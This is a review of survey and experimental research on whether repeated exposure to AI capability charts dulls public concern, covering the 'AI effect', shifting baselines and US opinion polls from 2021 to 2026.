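The general forecast raised both perceived intelligence and perceived danger. The effect on danger was 0.70 standard deviations, much larger than any effect Menon and Zhang's study is likely to have missed. The vaccine story raised perceived intelligence by almost as much, but people rated the system as slightly less dangerous, though this difference may not be real. People can therefore believe that AI has become more capable without becoming more afraid of it. The alarm value of a capability chart may depend heavily on whether readers think of vaccines or cyberattacks.

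Neither study included a group that read nothing about AI's abilities. The gap of about one point in perceived danger could mean that the impressive forecast frightened people, that the dismissive one calmed them, or both.

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) compared AI news with other scientific news. In March and April 2024, 1,491 US adults read three short texts, on language, medicine and romantic relationships. Half read about AI in each field, and half read about other discoveries, such as how babies learn language. People trusted the AI advances less, by 0.75 standard deviations in language, 0.23 in medicine and 1.22 in relationships.

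The researchers also asked participants whether each text made them feel afraid. Fear statistically accounted for about 16% of the trust gap in language but less than 8% in medicine, where lower excitement mattered more. But the paired texts differed in other ways. The AI text on relationships was about chatbot companions, while the alternative was about the brain chemistry of love. A reader might dislike the idea of a chatbot girlfriend without fearing AI progress in general.

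If people habituate to warnings about AI, those who have heard many should react less to another one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides some evidence on this. At the event, Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, then answered questions and objections. Before and after the event, 89 audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

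| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The event had less effect on people who had already heard more. Habituation would explain this, but people also learn less from an argument they already know. The estimates from before the event help separate these explanations. If repeated warnings had reduced people's concern, those with the most exposure should have started with lower estimates, but all the groups started at similar levels, with a median in the 40% to 60% range.

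The evidence is limited because all the attendees had chosen to hear a talk about AI causing human extinction, and no comparison group attended a different talk. Some attendees may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The question measured belief more than emotion, so it could have missed habituation of fear.

### Creative work with an AI label

Other experiments keep the work the same and change only who people think made it, so a lower rating for work they credit to a machine cannot come from a difference in quality.

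In an early set of such experiments, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) found that an AI label had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories (*Art-ificial Intelligence*). By June 2024 the same researchers had run 16 experiments, and the label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, enough to reduce a score of 5 to about 4.7, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The first experiments may have missed a small effect that became detectable with more data, or attitudes may have hardened as AI writing became common.

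In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) describes how researchers tried to remove the penalty for writing labelled as AI-generated. They tried different styles, gave the AI a name and a gender, and had people first read about its impressive abilities, but none of this reliably helped. The best explanation for the penalty was that readers found the labelled work less authentic. In two experiments the researchers also measured whether AI threatened readers' sense of identity, but this did not explain the lower ratings.

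*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found a similar preference in 556 people who judged literary passages, some with false labels. The labels shifted their judgements by 13.7 percentage points in favour of passages labelled as human, and shifted the judgements of 13 AI models by 34.3 points. The models learned from human writing and may reproduce its conventions, so a bias against AI work need not come from wounded pride.

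These results resemble the AI effect in that people think less of an achievement because a machine produced it, whatever its quality. But readers who value authenticity may always have held that standard, just as many people prefer a hand-knitted jumper to an identical one from a factory. The lower ratings may also not affect what people do. The economist Abel gave 654 people a short story, telling some that a person had written it and the rest that an AI had. Those told it was by an AI rated it lower, but they spent as much time on it and were willing to pay as much to finish it.

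### What people count as AI or intelligence

Surveys of how people define AI are often used as evidence for the AI effect. *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence* (Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson, 2024) reports a November 2023 survey in which 1,527 US adults said which technologies they considered AI.

| Technology | Share who consider it AI |
|---|---|
| Navigation apps | 31% |
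| Language translation tools | 38% |
| Spelling and grammar checkers | 39% |
| Humanoid robots that can converse | 58% |
| Virtual assistants | 60% |
| Chatbots | 61% |

Gustafson and colleagues conclude that people stop calling a technology AI once it becomes commonplace. The poll's ranking only roughly fits this account. Virtual assistants had been on phones for more than a decade, yet people called them AI about as often as chatbots. Few people had spoken to a humanoid robot, but robots scored slightly lower than both. A machine's ability to talk may matter more than its novelty. More importantly, the poll took place only once, so it cannot show that anyone who now doesn't call navigation apps AI ever did.

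Researchers have stricter standards for what counts as intelligent. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers in fields such as computing, linguistics and neuroscience between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current language models were intelligent. More of them considered ants intelligent, and fewer considered amoebas intelligent. About 56% of students considered the models intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers did not.

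If these researchers were choosing standards to exclude machines, they should have rated the abilities they thought machines lacked as the most relevant to intelligence. Reasoning fits this pattern, since 83% considered it relevant and 59% thought the models lacked it. But only 23% considered a physical body relevant, though 53% said the models lacked one. Across the ten criteria in the main analysis, the correlation between the share who considered a criterion relevant and the share who thought the models lacked it is only about 0.2.

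Opinion may also be shifting toward crediting AI models with understanding. In a 2022 survey, language researchers split evenly on whether models trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Two years later, only about a third of Højer and colleagues' respondents said that current models lacked understanding. The two surveys had different respondents and different questions, so the change is uncertain, but it is in the opposite direction from the AI effect.

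### Fear of machines that people do not consider intelligent

People answered questions about what makes us human in Santoro and Monin's research, about stories and poems in the label experiments, and about definitions in the surveys. Their answers don't show whether they fear AI, because people can fear a machine they consider stupid.

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated the minds of 26 entities, including several AI systems. They rated AI's ability to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and that of ants, and they thought ChatGPT no more able to feel pleasure or pain than a rock. Despite these low ratings, they considered a self-driving Tesla as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

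Many of the public's main worries about AI do not require an intelligent machine. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. asked people about 16 concerns, and they rated misinformation, scams and authoritarian control highest. A pensioner who loses money to a phone call that imitates a grandchild's voice has little reason to care whether the program was really thinking.

Discounting a machine's intelligence might still reduce fear somewhat. In Myers and Everett's first pilot study, one group read a dismissive claim that chatbots only repeat words without understanding them, which is close to what critics say when they exhibit the AI effect. This group expected AI to remain less intelligent than the average person and rated the danger about a point lower than the other group did. Even so, its average danger rating was 4.05, just above the midpoint of the scale.

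That text also predicted that AI would improve very little, which is a good reason to be less afraid of it, whatever one thinks of its intelligence. A cleaner experiment would give all participants the same forecast of AI capabilities but tell only half of them that none of these capabilities involve real intelligence. If both halves rated the danger equally, then denying that machines think would not make a capability chart any less alarming.

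## Public attention and concern measured over years

Most of the experiments on AI advances recorded people's answers within minutes of their reading something, but a capability chart has to work as a warning for years. Social media posts and repeated opinion polls cover periods that long. They suggest that people can stop remarking on a gradual change within about five years. They also show that Americans became more concerned about AI in 2023 and have stayed concerned, though charts probably had little to do with it.

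### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

The clearest field measurement of a shifting baseline concerns the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts by 12.8 million people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted a post as about the weather if it contained any word from a fixed list, and checked 6,000 posts by hand to see how well this worked.

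For each county and each week of the year, the researchers used the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 as a reference. Some places and seasons had warmed much more than others since then, so the researchers could compare how people reacted to an unusual temperature when it was new and when the last few years had been similar. Their model controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties.

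People posted more about the weather when a cold season was colder than the baseline, or when a hot, humid one was hotter. They stopped remarking on unusual cold once their county had had the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row. They lost interest in unusual heat even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, and the weather of two to four years earlier counted most.

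The researchers also scored the positive and negative language in posts that did not mention the weather. People's language became more negative in extreme temperatures, and still did after five to ten years of the same conditions, even though they had stopped talking about the temperatures by then. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* cites other research that found a similar lack of adaptation in suicide rates and visits to emergency departments.

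If capability charts follow this pattern, people could stop talking about AI progress and still be troubled by it. But unlike a graph, heat makes people uncomfortable whatever they expect, so alarm at a chart may fade more easily than a dislike of hot weather. Posts are also an imperfect measure of attention, because someone may notice a fifth freezing March in a row and not think it worth mentioning.

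### What a shifting baseline does to a steady trend

Moore and colleagues describe the baseline as a weighted average of past conditions:

*B* = *w*₂*T*₂ + *w*₃*T*₃ + … + *w*₈*T*₈

Here *B* is what people now regard as normal, *T*₂ is the temperature two years ago, *T*₃ the temperature three years ago, and so on. The weights *w* add up to 1 and reflect how much each year counts.

Suppose the weights make the baseline lag about four years behind the present, and the climate warms by 0.05°C a year. Each year then feels 0.05 × 4 = 0.2°C warmer than normal. After 50 years the climate is 2.5°C warmer than at the start, but the year still feels only 0.2°C warmer than normal. Natural variation can easily hide this difference. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated weights to 40 climate simulations with very high emissions, an average of 26% of years this century were cooler than people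 would expect.

The baseline may affect beliefs as well as conversation. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found that belief in climate change was related to how much a county's temperatures differed from those of its recent past, even after they controlled for its total warming since the 1980s.

AI abilities have grown far faster than temperatures. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, a baseline that lagged by four years would make the current time horizon about 175 times the length people considered normal, a difference nobody could miss. If the baseline lagged by only six months, the current horizon would be less than twice the normal length. In both cases the ratio stays the same as long as the doubling time does, so a steady trend would never seem more remarkable than it already does. No one has measured the lag for AI, but it could well be shorter than for the weather,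 because regular chatbot users try new versions several times a year.

### Attention lost to fear, fatigue and rival news

The danger from COVID-19 kept growing while people read about it every day. *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter* (Stevens, Oh and Taylor, 2021) examined whether frightening news loses its effect on people even as more people die. The study compared the anxiety in 1,465 news articles with the anxiety in related tweets over 11 months, and compared both with the US death toll.

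This is close to the question about capability charts, but a death toll never goes down, so any reaction that weakened during those months, for any reason, would appear to weaken as deaths rose. People also learned a great deal in that time about how the virus spread and how to avoid it, which could reasonably have made them calmer.

People can also lose interest in a danger because another one arrives. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* measured how often links that Americans shared on Facebook mentioned climate change or global warming. The daily median was 0.25% of all shared links from August 2019 to 23 March 2020, and 0.05% from 24 March to early August. This 80% drop was similar in every region. It happened because Americans were sharing links about the pandemic instead, not because they had suddenly grown used to climate change. Climate links had a second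 spike in the autumn. A fall in attention to AI during a war or a financial crisis would be equally poor evidence of habituation.

### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs proposed that public interest in many problems follows what he called the issue-attention cycle. At first specialists worry about a problem, but the public pays little attention. A dramatic event then alarms people, who are confident that someone will solve the problem soon. Later they realise how much a solution would cost. Interest declines as some people become discouraged, others find the subject too threatening to think about, and others get bored. After that the problem receives only occasional bursts of attention, although the agencies and laws that governments created when interest was high often survive.

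Of the three reasons Downs gave for the decline in public attention, only boredom resembles habituation. A rise and fall in the number of newspaper articles would fit his cycle whether readers had become bored or had despaired.

Attention to AI surged in the way Downs described. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published on 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Coverage rose tenfold after the launch, from a level already high by past standards, and journalists linked AI more closely with danger. Google searches surged too. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase in coverage could have been somewhat smaller.

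Ryazanov and colleagues note that Nguyen and Hekman, who studied leading British and American news outlets, found that coverage declined after 2018 and suggested that the hype had peaked that year. The tenfold rise came four years later. Fitting Downs's stages to a graph after the fact is much easier than telling a final decline from a pause.

AI may also not fit a single attention cycle. Downs thought that interest fades when a problem stops producing exciting events, and AI companies produce new ones every few months. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found spikes in news coverage around major AI breakthroughs and policy debates. Such spikes depend more on events than on how high a capability curve has risen, and a new point that falls on the predicted trend is seldom an event.

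### Attention to AI in 2025 and 2026

Surveys that ask people how much they have heard about AI show no decline so far. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of interviews with largely the same panel of about 1,300 US adults. The share who said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in February and March 2026 and 76% in June and July. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 70% of Americans considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024.

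These questions would be slow to detect a decline, because a person who read dozens of articles in 2023 and none since could still truthfully say they had heard a lot about AI. People can also be highly aware of AI without considering it a priority. In Epoch AI's comparison, fewer than 1% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

Several 2026 polls on whether AI was moving too fast give a rough idea of how people responded to events that autumn. In early September, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. From 24 to 28 September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults, and 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center had put the figure at 63% in February (*Roughly two-thirds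 of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

The mathematical breakthrough therefore had no obvious effect on this opinion. But the two polls worded the question differently, and Pew let people answer "not sure", which 16% did, so the comparison could hide a change of several points. Someone who had already said "too quickly" in February also could not give a stronger answer in September. The September poll came too early to show any response to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

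Other pollsters found similar majorities. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that six in ten registered voters said AI use was moving too quickly. A May poll cited by YouGov (2026) found 71%. A gap of about ten points between pollsters in the same year is as large as many of the changes people hope to detect over time, so trends are much easier to trust when one organisation repeats the same question.

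### Polls that repeat the same question

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has the longest such series, with six surveys since 2021. Ipsos has polled several countries every year since 2022, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects the results. The AIMS survey (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) of Americans' views on AI ran in 2021, 2023 and 2024. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* covers the first two rounds, and Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) cover the third in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated many of its 2025 questions a year later.

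The table shortens some of the questions and gives the share of people who chose the answer in brackets.

| Source | Question | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? (more concerned than excited) | Nov 2021: 37%; Dec 2022: 38%; Aug 2023: 52%; Aug 2024: 51%; June 2025: 50%; June 2026: 52% |
| Stanford HAI (Ipsos) | Products and services using AI make me nervous (agree) | 2022: 39%; 2023: 52%; 2024: 50%; 2025: 52% |
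| *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (AIMS) | AI may be harmful to me personally (agree) | 2021: 51%; 2023: 59% |
| Pauketat and colleagues (AIMS) | Ban the development of sentient AI (support) | 2021: 58%; 2023: 62%; 2024: 66% |
| Gallup | Does AI do more harm or more good? (more harm) | 2023: 40%; 2025: 31%; 2026: 39% |
| Quinnipiac University | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? (more harm) | Apr 2025: 44%; Mar 2026: 55% |
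| Quinnipiac University | How concerned are you that AI may make your job obsolete? (workers who were very or somewhat concerned) | May 2023: 24%; Apr 2025: 21%; Mar 2026: 30% |
| Pew Research Center | What will AI do to US jobs over the next 20 years? (fewer jobs) | Aug 2024: 64%; June 2026: 71% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | What impact will AI have on the US over the next 10 years? (negative) | Feb–Mar 2026: 42%; June–July 2026: 39% |

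Concern was higher in 2026 than in 2021 or 2022, but it did not rise steadily. In Pew's series, almost all of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after ChatGPT's launch. Ipsos found a jump of similar size between 2022 and 2023, although the countries it surveys have changed. Concern then levelled off in both series. In Gallup's polls, concern fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, then rose eight points the following year.

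A few of these changes may partly reflect survey methods. Pew's 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, and later versions dropped that description. The choice of participants also matters a great deal. In 2024 Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to two samples of Americans. In one sample, 66% supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 57% in the other. That nine-point gap is larger than the eight-point rise in the AIMS series over three years. The series always uses the more representative source, but the authors still advise caution about its trends.

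Part of the rise in Quinnipiac's polls came from people making up their minds. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives grew by 11 points, while the share who expected more good fell by only four. The other seven points match a drop in the share who gave no opinion, from 18% to 11%.

### Whether rising concern refutes habituation

Pew's measure of public concern about AI rose from 37% to 52% instead of falling. This refutes a strong version of the habituation claim, in which repeated news about AI soon leaves the public calm. The rise is much less informative about weaker versions, because habituation takes repeated exposure and concern jumped when the news was fresh.

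The following three years are harder to interpret. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both Pew's August 2023 survey and its June 2026 survey. Between those surveys, time horizons would have grown more than 250-fold at the average pace METR has measured since 2023. If concern depended directly on AI's abilities, it should have risen. A defender of habituation can argue that people's reactions to each advance weakened just enough to offset the growth in those abilities.

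That argument assumes that the public noticed the growth, but Gallup's results cast doubt on this. Gallup asked in 2023 and 2026 whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. The share who answered "worse" fell most for driving a car (seven points), financial advice (six) and medical advice (five). On every task that Gallup asked about in both years, Americans still thought AI did worse than people. People who think AI has improved only slightly would naturally stay about as concerned as before, so steady concern need not mean that their alarm has faded.

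Those answers are also evidence against the strong form of the AI effect, since people gave AI slightly more credit for these tasks as it improved. But they still gave it very little credit, and someone who dismisses each new ability would answer much the same way as someone who has never heard of the ability.

Pew's question could also have missed a real increase in concern. Pew asks whether concern outweighs excitement, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times. A 0-to-10 scale of concern would have recorded the difference.

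Surprise could also explain the recent rise in the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of Americans said in March 2026 that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Under comparator theories, a chart should keep its effect on people who are still surprised by AI's pace.

### Differences by age and exposure

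Pew's flat average hides large movements in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks down by age the share who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
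| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Americans aged 50 to 64 became steadily less concerned about AI after 2023, as one would expect from habituation, while adults under 30 became more concerned. In Gallup's polling, the share of adults under 30 who said AI did more harm than good also rose, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

Young adults are also the group that hears most about AI. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, 89% of those under 30 had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 69% of those aged 65 and over. If exposure alone reduced concern, it should have reduced theirs first. But they are also entering the job market, and in Pew's survey 73% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. Their job prospects could be raising their concern faster than habituation lowers it. The people in the under-30 group also change over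 time, since someone who was 29 in 2021 had left it by 2026.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, however, found that 29% of frequent AI users expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Regular use may have made people comfortable with AI, or people who disliked AI may have avoided it. Stanford HAI's report shows that AI experts, who presumably see more capability charts than anyone, are more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on medicine, work and the economy. But optimists are more likely to choose a career in AI, so neither comparison establishes that exposure reduces concern.

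### Jobs, electricity bills, data centres and children

People may have become more worried about AI for reasons that no capability chart shows. If so, a chart could have lost most of its power to alarm people while concern grew.

Jobs are the most obvious reason. The share of workers who feared that AI would make their own job obsolete fell slightly between 2023 and 2025, then rose from 21% to 30% in a year, according to Quinnipiac University. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 73% in 2025. Fear for one's job is a response to what AI can do, so a capability chart could have contributed to it, but so could layoffs or a friend who can't find work as a programmer.

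The evidence is clearest for data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Annenberg ran two survey rounds about four months apart in 2026, and 1,241 people took part in both. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between the rounds. The increase was just as large when the researchers looked only at changes in each person's answers, and it was similar among people who used AI often and people who never did.

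Over the same months, the share who expected AI to harm the country fell from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. People can turn sharply against one part of the AI industry without becoming more worried about AI, so the 12-point rise is not evidence of growing alarm about AI in general.

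Much of the opposition to data centres seems to be about money. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of people supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill and to 12% if it would add $50. When asked for their biggest concern, 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses. The concerns about electricity would apply even if the data centre were not used for AI.

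In the second round of Annenberg's survey, 61% of adults expected AI to make children less safe online, more than the 58% who expected it to harm employment. Parents can have reasons for concern that don't depend on the abilities shown in capability charts, since a chatbot can give a lonely teenager bad advice without being able to do a 16-hour programming task. Annenberg asked about 13 possible effects of AI in all, from privacy to the creative arts, but not about the loss of human control that many people who share capability charts have in mind.

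Other polls suggest that people do care about control. Labow reports that about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. The poll asked this only once, so it can't show whether the figure had been rising. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, but respondents could have been thinking of children, bills or catastrophe.

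Public debate may have encouraged these more immediate worries. Bruinsma and colleagues studied 74 Swedish newspaper opinion pieces about AI and found that, from 2022 onwards, the pieces put more emphasis on concrete, short-term risks. The sample is small and comes from one country, but it covers the years in which concern rose in Pew's and Ipsos's polls.

### Data that would separate the explanations

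A tracking poll could measure the effect of a chart directly. In each round, the pollster would show the latest capability chart to a random half of the participants before asking everyone how concerned they were about AI. Suppose that in the first round 50% of those who see no chart are concerned, compared with 60% of those who see one, and that three years later the figures are 60% and 62%. The chart's effect has shrunk from ten points to two, but an ordinary poll, which shows no chart, would record only the ten-point rise in concern.

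Such a study would need about 1,200 people in each half of each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large. Some existing polls are big enough, such as Pew's June 2026 survey, which had 3,488 participants. Detecting a smaller drop, such as the chart's effect falling from ten points to five, would take more than 3,000 people in each half.

The pollster should also ask participants whether they had seen a similar chart before. If the chart's effect shrank only among those who had, repetition would be the likely cause. If it shrank equally among those who hadn't, they might have become familiar with AI progress in other ways, or general concern might have risen so high that a chart could add little. The same poll could test for the AI effect by asking people in each round how much intelligence the tasks require.

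Menon and Zhang's experiment on AI job forecasts came close to this design, but they ran it only once. Annenberg follows the same panel of people over time, but without showing them any experimental material.

Pollsters could estimate how much of the concern about AI comes from data centres and electricity bills by comparing different places, as Moore and colleagues did with counties that had different weather histories. If concern rose as much in places with no planned data centres and stable electricity prices, those grievances would not be the main cause. Comparing parents with childless people of the same age would help to isolate worries about chatbots, and comparing workers with retired people would help to isolate worries about jobs. Pew's figures hint that worries about jobs contribute, since concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 between 2023 and 2026 but did not rise among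 those aged 65 and over.

A pollster who interviewed a few hundred people every day could also check whether concern changed after METR published a new result, an AI system broke into a network, or electricity companies announced higher prices. Annual polls combine the effects of all these events in one number. The pollster would need to record how many participants had heard of each event, because a chart that only 5% of people saw could move the national average by at most five points, even if it frightened everyone who saw it.
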